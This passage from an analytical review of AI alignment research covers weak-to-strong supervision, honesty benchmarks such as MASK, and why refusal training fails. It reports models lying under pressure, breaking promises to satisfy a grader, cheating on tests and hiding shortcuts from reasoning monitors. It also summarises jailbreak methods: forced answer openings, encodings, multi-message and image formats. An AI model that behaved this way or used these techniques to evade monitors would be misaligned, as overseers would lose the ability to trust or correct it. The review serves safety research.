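The last two columns make it possible to split that gap. For a student trained on $S$ and tested on $T$, write $m^{*}_S$ and $m^{*}_T$ for the large models trained on correct labels from each dataset, and $A(m, T)$ for the accuracy of a model $m$ on $T$:

$$\underbrace{A(m^{*}_T, T) - A(m_S, T)}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{A(m^{*}_T, T) - A(m^{*}_S, T)}_{\text{loss with correct labels}} + \underbrace{A(m^{*}_S, T) - A(m_S, T)}_{\text{extra loss from weak labels}}$$

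In the example, the total gap is 11.82 points. A model trained on correct PKU-SafeRLHF labels would also have lost 9.87 of those points, and the other 1.95 come from the weak labels.

The ordinary student trailed the model trained on the new dataset by an average of 6.37 points across all 24 transfers. With correct labels instead of weak ones, the gap was still 5.22 points, so a perfect supervisor would have removed only 1.15 points, less than a fifth of the loss.

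For the 12 harmlessness transfers, the accuracies imply an average gap of about 3.0 points, of which about 1.0 comes from weak labels. The average is low because four of the gaps are negative. Models trained on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL unexpectedly did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The cause is unclear, though noise in PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels is a plausible explanation. Without the transfers to that dataset, the average gap is about 6.6 points, of which about 0.7 comes from weak labels.

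Some models also differ from the averages. The Llama student that gained nothing on RAIL trailed a RAIL-trained model by 2.57 points, and weak labels account for 1.75 points of that gap. But small differences like these are hard to interpret. The standard deviations across the three training runs never exceed 0.77 points, and, oddly, about two fifths of them are exactly 0.72 or 0.77. It seems safest to ignore any single difference of less than a point.

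"Correct" here means only that an answer matches the dataset's own label, and the datasets use different labeling standards. Anthropic's labels come from people choosing between two answers, PKU-SafeRLHF's from judgments of which answer is safer, and RAIL's from scores on several criteria for responsible AI. A model that applies the PKU-SafeRLHF standard perfectly would still lose points on Anthropic Harmless wherever the two standards conflict. Some of the 5.22 points may therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer, and no method of training on one dataset could recover that part. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, writing styles and labeling policies changed together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

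Good transfer can also be misleading when datasets share a shortcut. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer is usually the shorter one. It is longer in only 43% of Anthropic Harmless pairs, 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 34% of RAIL pairs. A reward model that favored shorter answers would beat chance on all three, so good results across these datasets don't show that a model has learned to recognize harm.

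### Keeping hidden states close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls the student's hidden states toward features of that dataset, at the expense of more general features from pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the hidden states. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same text as the student. At each token of an answer, the method compares the two models' final-layer hidden states, $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$:

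$$D(x, y) = \frac{1}{d\,n} \sum_{t} \big\| h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\|^2$$

The sum runs over the $n$ tokens of the answer $y$, and $d$ is the length of a hidden state, so $D$ is the average squared change per number. For a pair of answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, let $q$ be the supervisor's probability that $y_a$ is better and $p$ the student's. The full loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda\big[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big]$$

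The first two terms pull the student toward the supervisor's judgments, and the last keeps the student's hidden states near their starting values. Developers discard the frozen copy after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

ANCHOR reduced the average gap on new data from 6.37 points to 5.45, and it had the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Nearly all of the improvement came from the helpfulness datasets. On harmlessness, the average gap fell only from about 3.0 points to 2.7. The best harmlessness result was for the Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose gain over its supervisor on RAIL rose from 2.26 points to 4.62. For the student trained on Anthropic Harmless, the gain on RAIL rose from zero to about half a point at most. For the Qwen student trained on the same data, the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 2.05 points to less than 1.

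The clearest failure was a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It matched its supervisor's accuracy when trained without ANCHOR but fell 2.61 points below it when trained with ANCHOR. Changing the strength of the penalty or moving it to other layers did not close the gap. Even the large Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels was about a point less accurate than the small supervisor on this test, so the cause seems to be the mismatch between the two datasets.

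Le and colleagues report that, on new data, the ANCHOR student trained on weak labels did only 0.23 points worse than models trained on correct labels, compared with 1.15 points worse for the ordinary student. The comparison is a little unfair because the correct-label models were trained without anchoring. Some of the apparent recovery from weak labels may be a general benefit of anchoring that those models would also have gained. Training them with ANCHOR as well would show whether this is the case.

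Some evidence supports the explanation based on hidden states. The team froze three Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states of each, using correct labels. The classifier was more accurate with the anchored model's states than with the ordinary student's, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. Cruder ways of limiting fine-tuning, such as stopping early or adjusting fewer parameters, helped less. A penalty on changes to the parameters did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but much worse on Anthropic Helpful.

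However, the strongest of the three penalty strengths tested kept the hidden states closest to the pretrained model's but reduced accuracy. The weakest ($\lambda = 10^{-4}$) worked best, so an even weaker penalty might work better still.

### The same labels in a different order

If most of the loss remains with correct labels, changing the rest of the training procedure could matter more than improving the supervisor. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide some evidence for this from ordinary safety training, where no weaker model supervises a stronger one. They trained language models to refuse. The labels came from two existing preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, after GPT-4o-mini removed pairs that looked unsuitable for safety training.

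The filter kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs that had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, since annotators had only picked the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe, often because annotators had preferred a more helpful answer to a refusal. Le and colleagues used data from the same two collections and treated the original labels as correct, which is another reason to be cautious about their harmlessness figures.

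Kumar and colleagues started with Llama, Qwen and Yi models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. They trained each with direct preference optimization, either in the standard way, with the pairs in random order, or with a method called Staged-Competence that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. To estimate how hard a pair is, the untrained model first writes its own answer $\hat{y}$ to the prompt. A separate program turns that answer, the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$ into vectors $e$ and compares their directions:

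$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

A high $m$ means that the model's own answer already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. The method sorts the pairs by $m$ and divides them into three stages. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and draws from a growing share $c$ of them:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01$$

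Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps in the stage. Half of the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage, and about 71% after half of it. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next, so the penalty for moving away from the reference starts again from zero.

The researchers then compared the harmful requests in the training data with those in three public safety tests. Some harm categories were rare in training, each making up less than 5% of the prompts. Together, these categories made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Across the three models combined, the rate of harmful responses in these categories was 29.7% with standard training and 7.5% with Staged-Competence. In the more common categories, the rates were 16.5% and 4.4%.

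Kumar and colleagues emphasize that harmful responses fell more in categories with few training examples. That is true in percentage points, but the proportional reduction was similar, at about 75% in the rare categories and 73% in the common ones. The method seems to have made the models safer in both groups, and harmful responses remained about 1.7 times as common in the rare categories. However, categories with little training data were not always less safe. Under standard training, the models complied with 21.6% of requests involving illegal activity, the subject of about a quarter of the training prompts, and with no requests involving child sexual abuse, the subject of less than 1%.

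The order of the examples explains only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three tests and three models, the harmful response rate was 23.5% with standard training and 9.9% with Staged-Competence. Showing the same pairs once per pass in a fixed order from easy to hard, without the other changes, gave about 19.3%. A single stage with a growing pool of pairs and a fixed reference model gave about 13.9%.

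These differences barely appeared on held-out pairs from the training data. For Qwen, the models trained with the standard method and with the single growing pool recognized the safe answer in 86.1% and 86.0% of those pairs, but their average harmful response rates on the safety tests were 38.1% and 18.8%.

Label quality still appears to matter. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 45,175 pairs from another dataset, BeaverTails, which they think is noisier even after cleaning. With standard training on this larger set, Llama gave harmful responses to 72.2% of test requests, compared with about 22% after training on the smaller one. The new dataset also had fewer distinct prompts relative to its number of pairs, so noise may not be the whole explanation. Still, preference accuracy may understate how much bad labels change what a model writes. Staged-Competence reduced the harmful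 response rate only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama, but from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen.

The practical benefit is also smaller for models that already refuse well. When the researchers started from the normal releases of the same three models, standard training left harmful response rates between zero and 6.7%, and Staged-Competence lowered the highest to 3.8%. GPT-4o-mini both filtered the training data and graded the answers, which could favor models that had learned its classifications of harm. Its grades matched those of human graders on 93% of 200 sampled answers, and nearly all of its errors were harmful answers graded as safe.

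### Collecting examples where the model fails

Another approach changes which prompts the model trains on. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts that made small models give harmful answers, followed by training the models on their own answers to those prompts. Automated evaluators scored the answers for safety and helpfulness, so this is weak supervision in the wide sense. The evaluators, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, were larger than the trained models, which had only 1 to 2 billion. This is the opposite of the weak-to-strong arrangement.

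In each round, one model expanded a seed prompt into a new request, and another disguised the request's intent. The target model answered several times, and the evaluators' scores determined which answers it was trained to prefer. Successful attacks became training data for the two attacking models, so their attacks could adapt as the target's weaknesses changed.

Saha and colleagues compared their models with models given the same type of preference training on about 70,000 human-labeled examples from the PKU collection. Their own models were 17.1% safer on a set of attack prompts and 12.3% safer on SALAD-Bench, a broad safety test, with as little as one eleventh of the training data.

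This suggests that examples chosen to match a model's failures can help more than a larger set of human judgments. But the human-labeled data may have been a weak baseline, since Kumar and colleagues found that many of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. The two training sets also differed in their prompts, their labels and who wrote the answers. Isolating the effect of better coverage would require giving both sets of prompts to the same model and having the same evaluators label its answers.

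### Whether robustness passes from supervisor to student

In the work described so far, the supervisor taught the student only a task, and any robustness in the student was a by-product. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student can pick up robustness from the labels of a supervisor trained to be robust, using the narrow weak-to-strong setting. The figures below come from their preprint. The final version (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) has the same title and reaches the same overall conclusion.

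The models were small classifiers built on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The supervisor had 14 million parameters and the student 410 million. To test robustness to shifted data, the team had the models classify film reviews as positive or negative after the reviews were rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English. To test adversarial robustness, the team used six language tasks with inputs that attack programs had altered, for example by adding typos or swapping in similar words. These classifiers do not chat or refuse requests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about safety behavior.

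The team compared three training regimes:

- No robustness training for either model.
- Robustness training for the supervisor only. The student trains on its labels in the ordinary way.
- Robustness training for both.

For shifted data, robustness training meant adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. For adversarial inputs, it meant mixing clean examples $x$ with altered ones $x'$, weighted by $\lambda$:

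$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its loss, and $y$ is the label. The student trained this way with the supervisor's labels in place of $y$.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested fairness, as the difference between the shares of men and women a model predicted to have high incomes, and privacy, as the share of private email text an attacker could extract. They said that a property had passed from weak to strong if the student did better on it than its supervisor, and the ceiling model did better than the student:

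| Robustness or other special training | Fairness | Shifted data | Adversarial inputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Robustness to shifted data carried over from the supervisor to the student in every training regime. When only the supervisor was trained with noise, it was right on 72% of the restyled reviews and the student on 75%, so the student apparently did not need noise in its own training to outperform the supervisor.

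Adversarial robustness was harder to transfer. Adversarial training raised the supervisor's accuracy on altered inputs from 71% to 78%. The student trained on its labels also became more robust, but it did not reach 78%. The "No" in the table means that labels alone did not transfer all of the improvement. The student outperformed its supervisor again only after it received adversarial training too.

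Even that result depended on a very weak supervisor. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the student no longer became more robust than its supervisor when both models received the training, whether the student had 410 million parameters or 1 billion. The larger supervisor was itself more robust, so it was harder to surpass. With the 14-million-parameter supervisor, even a student of 6.9 billion parameters still became more robust than its supervisor. The 70-million-parameter result is therefore more worrying for anyone who hopes to use this method with capable supervisors.

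Privacy never carried over from the supervisor to the student, which makes sense because the supervisor's labels cannot stop a larger student from memorizing its own training text. Training the supervisor with privacy protection cut its extraction rate from 18% to 14%, but the student's rate fell only from 45% to 44%. When the student was also trained with privacy protection, its rate fell to 26%.

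The experiment did not include a fourth regime, in which only the student receives robustness training. Without it, we cannot tell whether the supervisor's robustness contributed to the success in the last row of the table. The altered inputs used for training and testing also came from the same collection, made with five attack programs. A student could have learned patterns specific to those programs, which would help little against an adaptive attack.

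## Whether honesty holds where the supervisor cannot check

When a student learns to favor apologies instead of harmless answers, developers can collect more examples on which the two rules give different answers. This is harder for honesty. A student might learn to give the answer it has most reason to think true, or the answer the supervisor will accept. Both rules lead to the same labels on questions the supervisor can check. They produce different answers only on questions the supervisor cannot check, and there the supervisor cannot reliably label the honest answer as better.

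Suppose a supervisor grades answers to 1,000 tax questions and can check 800 of them. On the other 200, it approves whichever answer sounds familiar, and in 60 cases the familiar answer is false. A student that always answers correctly gets 940 approvals, and a student that always gives the answer the supervisor will approve gets 1,000. If the developers throw out the 200 questions the supervisor cannot check, both students score 800 out of 800, so the labels no longer favor either one. How a student trained on these labels answers the questions the supervisor cannot check then depends on its pretraining and the details of its fine-tuning.

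To study whether honesty holds where the supervisor cannot check, researchers need questions that they can check but the supervisor cannot. Weak-to-strong experiments provide such questions because the researchers have correct labels that they do not give to the small model acting as supervisor.

### Cases the student could know and the supervisor does not

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, using weak supervision in the narrow sense. They mainly tested harmlessness and ran only a small pilot on honesty. They asked where a student goes wrong when a second training goal conflicts with the supervisor's labels, and in particular whether it does so where the supervisor would not notice.

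In the first set of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. Each example was a prompt with a more harmless and a less harmless answer. They used 4,000 correctly labeled examples to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing.

Let $M(x)$ be the probability a model gives to the truly harmless answer being the better one. A model "knows" a case if $M(x) \ge 0.75$. The region of interest contains the test cases that the ceiling model knows and the supervisor does not. The same student model then went through three kinds of training:

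- No conflict. The student learns only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels.
- Explicit conflict. An extra loss pushes the student further toward the harmful answer whenever it already favors that answer.
- Implicit conflict. The student also learns from 4,000 correctly labeled helpfulness pairs.

Some cases that the student gets right without a conflict become wrong with one. The deception score is the share of these spoiled cases that fall in the region of interest:

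$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{spoiled cases the ceiling model knows and the supervisor does not}}{\text{all spoiled cases}}$$

If a conflict spoils 200 cases and 70 of them are in that region, the score is 0.35.

All the reward-model scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and with weaker supervisors. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in preference training, where the training data showed which answer the supervisor preferred but not its confidence. The pattern also appeared with Mistral and Llama 3 students, and with three other confidence thresholds. However, they ran each experiment only once. In the main preference experiments, students of the two smallest supervisors were also less accurate than their supervisors, so weak-to-strong training was not working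 well in those cases.

The honesty pilot used GPT-2 models and unanswerable questions, with 400 examples for each of the three purposes. The honest response was to decline, and the conflict came from 2,000 helpfulness pairs. Some of the spoiled cases again fell in the region of interest. The pilot is a narrow test of honesty because it covers admitting ignorance but not giving a true answer that the supervisor would reject.

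Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the deception score. Training only on correct, confident labels did not lower it, and giving less weight to uncertain labels helped little. It worked better to have the weak model label data for a mid-sized model, which then labeled data for Mistral-7B. This consistently lowered the score and improved accuracy, although much of the problem remained. They attribute the improvement to the fact that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases the weak model's does not.

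### Is it deception?

Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students work out what their supervisors do not know and misbehave in those cases. A simpler explanation is that a student learns good behavior less firmly in those cases, so any competing pressure disrupts it there first.

For the explicit conflict, this follows almost directly from the loss. Writing $M_s$ for the student's probability and $M_w$ for the supervisor's, the reward-model version is:

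$$\text{CE}(M_s, M_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(M_s, 0)\cdot \mathbb{1}[M_s < 0.5], \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The first term pulls the student toward the supervisor's probability. The second pulls it toward the harmful answer, but only while it already favors that answer. Imagine a student that can fit each training case separately. Among values of $M_s$ below 0.5, the loss is lowest where the two pulls balance:

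$$M_s = \frac{M_w}{1+\alpha} = \frac{M_w}{1.5}$$

This value is below 0.5 only if $M_w < 0.75$. When the supervisor is more confident than that, its label returns the student to the harmless answer. The extra loss can therefore make the student's answer harmful only in cases with $M_w$ below 0.75, which Yang and colleagues define as cases the supervisor does not know. A real student generalizes from one case to another, so the match will be imperfect. But the loss still concentrates the damage in cases the supervisor does not know, even if the student has no information about which cases those are.

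The implicit conflict has no such built-in link, but one of the paper's examples suggests how one could arise. When a user asks how to steal electricity, the supervisor gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.43, and the ceiling model gives it 0.99. The student trained without a conflict gives it 0.53, which is barely correct, and the conflict lowers this to 0.30. The same change in log-odds would lower a more firmly learned case from 0.80 to about 0.60, which is still correct. If students are often this unsure where their supervisors are unsure, a general shift toward helpfulness would cause errors in those cases first.

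Yang and colleagues argue against a mechanical explanation by showing that the deception score grows faster than the region as students get stronger. But this could also happen without any strategy by the student. Suppose the supervisor does not know half of the test cases, and the conflict spoils cases at random within that half. If the ceiling model knows 40% of that half, the region covers 20% of the data and the score is 0.4. If a stronger ceiling model knows 80%, the region covers 40% and the score is 0.8. The score rises by 40 points and the region by 20, even though the student's behavior has not changed. For the same reason, a score above zero is evidence of deception only if it is higher than the score that cases spoiled by chance would give.

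Training only on the supervisor's confident labels did not fix the problem, which is evidence against one version of the simple explanation, that wrong labels alone are the cause. But it is weak evidence about whether the student is acting strategically, because the filtering leaves the student without labels for the cases its supervisor finds difficult, and it may still learn those cases poorly.

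It is also unclear whether the student lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Yang and colleagues did not measure the student's beliefs. They inferred what it could know from the ceiling model, a separate copy trained on correct labels. The student may have forgotten the distinction, or never learned to apply it. Many studies of lying models have a similar gap. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

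"Deception" therefore seems too strong a word for this result, but a supervisor that tests its student only on cases the supervisor understands will miss these errors, whatever caused them. A better test of whether the student errs strategically would keep the labels fixed and change what the student believes about its supervisor. If the errors moved to wherever the student believed the supervisor was ignorant, forgetting could not explain the shift.

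### Following the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a similar method on much larger models. They studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Automated graders scored the model's work, so the evidence concerns ordinary reinforcement learning rather than weak supervision.

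The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete the task by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

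| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points early in training to 78 late. Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the gap arose because the documents about a grader that rewards honesty lowered that rate. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

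Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints are simply better at absorbing documents. They used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks, and set the grader's supposed preference against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. During training, the model became more likely to side with the grader against each of the three. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the others against each other, which would be odd if later checkpoints were only better at absorbing documents. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but mixed on two other main evaluations.

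They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four evaluations.

This is better evidence than Yang and colleagues' that a student does what its supervisor will accept, because changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. It does not show what the model would do if it believed nobody could check its answer. Højmark and colleagues expect a model that tries to please the grader to generalize poorly in that case, because it would have no grader to please, but they did not test this. The results also do not describe the released version of o3, which had further training.

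Their experiments with models that game their tests suggest that training on flawed rewards makes the problem worse. They compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift in coding style toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15 points.

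### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can check it for signs of cheating that the answer does not reveal. This works only if the reasoning remains informative, and penalizing a model for what it writes there can remove the evidence without stopping the cheating.

Google has some direct evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training penalized the model for shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In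 a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

The other figures suggest that the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total grew by 26%, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Open shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features of solutions, not a count of shortcuts. Still, a developer who monitored only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had become much rarer when it had probably become more common.

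Like Google, Anthropic has trained on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents. Redwood warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if developers use the affected models to start their training.

### Honesty under pressure

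Truthfulness tests often use neutral questions, which put little pressure on a model to answer falsely. Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty under such pressure. Each of its 1,500 human-written examples, 1,000 of them public, pairs a factual claim with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, for instance by asking for a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.

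In the test, the model first responds to the pressure prompt. To find out what it believes, it is then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further questions for yes-or-no claims. The answer under pressure counts as a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and contradict it. A mistaken model will be wrong in both settings, so it does not count as lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure, including asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood and asking it to continue a draft that contains one.

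Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that few newer ones report a score, so the relationship with computing power may no longer hold.

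Ren and colleagues then tried to make two Llama 2 models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful improved the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion one. A second method trained each model to move its hidden states toward those it has when told to be honest, which improved the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Both methods therefore carried over to situations with pressure to lie, but neither came close to eliminating lies. The honesty score is also the share of examples without a lie, so a model that learns to dodge the question improves its score without telling the truth more often.

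Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (November 2025) reported larger gains. It compared honesty methods across five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. According to its summary, fine-tuning on generic honesty data raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Because the data was generic, this is encouraging evidence that honesty training can carry over to lies it did not target. However, researchers had made these models dishonest on purpose, and the finding of Cooney and colleagues applies here too. If such a model does not hold the hidden belief, training could change its answers without making it more honest.

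None of this tests honesty on questions that nobody can check, because the researchers needed to know when a model was lying. The closest substitute for a supervisor on those questions is a lie detector, which looks for signs of lying and does not need the correct answer. In Anthropic's comparison, asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie worked fairly well. Given one lie and one honest statement, it would rate the lie as more suspicious 82% to 88% of the time.

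Developers could train a model against a lie detector, but the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that such training reduced deception only when the detector caught a high share of lies, the training used answers that the current model had not written, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet on unfamiliar questions. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models and tested them on other kinds of lies. The detectors barely beat models that were only instructed to look for lies, and larger models instructed this way often did better than the detectors.

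## Why trained refusals fail under adversarial prompts

The supervisor usually knows to label a request for bomb-making instructions as one the model should refuse. Models trained on such labels still answer some of these requests when a user rewords or disguises them. Nearly all the research on why this happens concerns models with ordinary safety training and no weak supervisor.

### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

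Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes and designed attacks to test them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One type of attack tells the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary text. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and pretraining then makes a refusal less likely to come next. Under this attack, GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack ruled out the usual wording of refusals and worked on 8 of the 32 requests. A version with the rules reversed worked on none. The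 numbers are small, but the comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read an unusual format without learning to refuse harmful requests in it. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests when they were written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one and gave 29 unclear responses, apparently because it was not capable enough to read the encoding.

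Combinations of attacks worked best, with success rates of up to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 seems to have had special training against harmful role play. It resisted every role-play attack, and even refused a harmless request in that format, but this did not protect it from the other attacks.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve either problem. Safety training penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point, so it has to trade off refusing against continuing text as before. Larger models can also read more formats, and safety training would have to cover each one. The three models are more than three years old and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument does not depend on those rates.

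### The same request in a different form

Mismatched generalization is easiest to study when the meaning of a request stays fixed. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) compares harmful requests that have the same content but different forms. Attacks on text models succeeded 21.0% of the time when the request came in one message and 24.1% when it came in several. For requests shown as images of text, the rates were 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several.

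The two text averages are close, but different attacks succeeded in each format, so a developer who tested only one would have learned rather little about the other. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. When the attack asked for an answer in Tamil, however, Opus was more vulnerable to a single message: the attack succeeded 36% of the time that way and 10% over several messages.

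Some of the low rates reflect poor comprehension. The models correctly understood only 2.8% of the image requests in Welsh or Tamil, and an answer that misses the point of a harmful request counts as safe. That protection would disappear in a model that reads those languages better.

Broomfield and colleagues also tried a defense in which GPT-4o first rewrote each request in plain English, and the system refused if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. On the two image formats that had worked best against GPT-4o, this cut attack success from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. The same model did both the rewriting and the refusing, so it could understand most of these requests and would refuse them in a familiar form, but the unfamiliar form often failed to trigger a refusal.

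### How far refusal training reaches into an answer

Safety training can also cover too little of the answer. Researchers measure this by comparing the next-token distributions of two versions of a model, one safe and one unsafe, after the same text. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the safe model's distribution and $Q$ the unsafe model's, the divergence at position $t$ of an answer $y$ to question $q$ is:

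$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t) = \sum_{y_t} P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer. If the safe model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% and the unsafe model gives them 5% and 95%, the divergence is about 2.65. Later in the answer, if the safe model gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the unsafe model gives each 50%, the divergence is only 0.02.

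*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with a copy fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the two models' next-token probabilities differed most at the start of the answer and less as it went on. More than half of the ten most likely tokens were the same for both models, and the overlap grew with the length of the text. The safe model therefore gave substantial probability to many of the tokens the unsafe model would choose. Zhao and colleagues exploited this by using small models to steer a large one.

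They also found that the 13-billion-parameter chat model diverged more from the unsafe 7-billion-parameter model, and took this as a sign that larger models resist better. That seems doubtful, because the unsafe model was a modified copy of the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and a model of another size would probably differ from it more anyway.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same decline in divergence when they compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions. They call the pattern shallow safety alignment. The decline alone does not establish that safety alignment is shallow because, as they note, Lin and colleagues had already found a similar decline outside safety. The other experiments by Qi and colleagues are more persuasive because they changed the start of the answer and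 observed what followed.

One test forced pretrained models with no safety training to begin their answers with a stock refusal. Without the forced start, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, and Gemma to 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the refusal's wording. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making the first few words likely.

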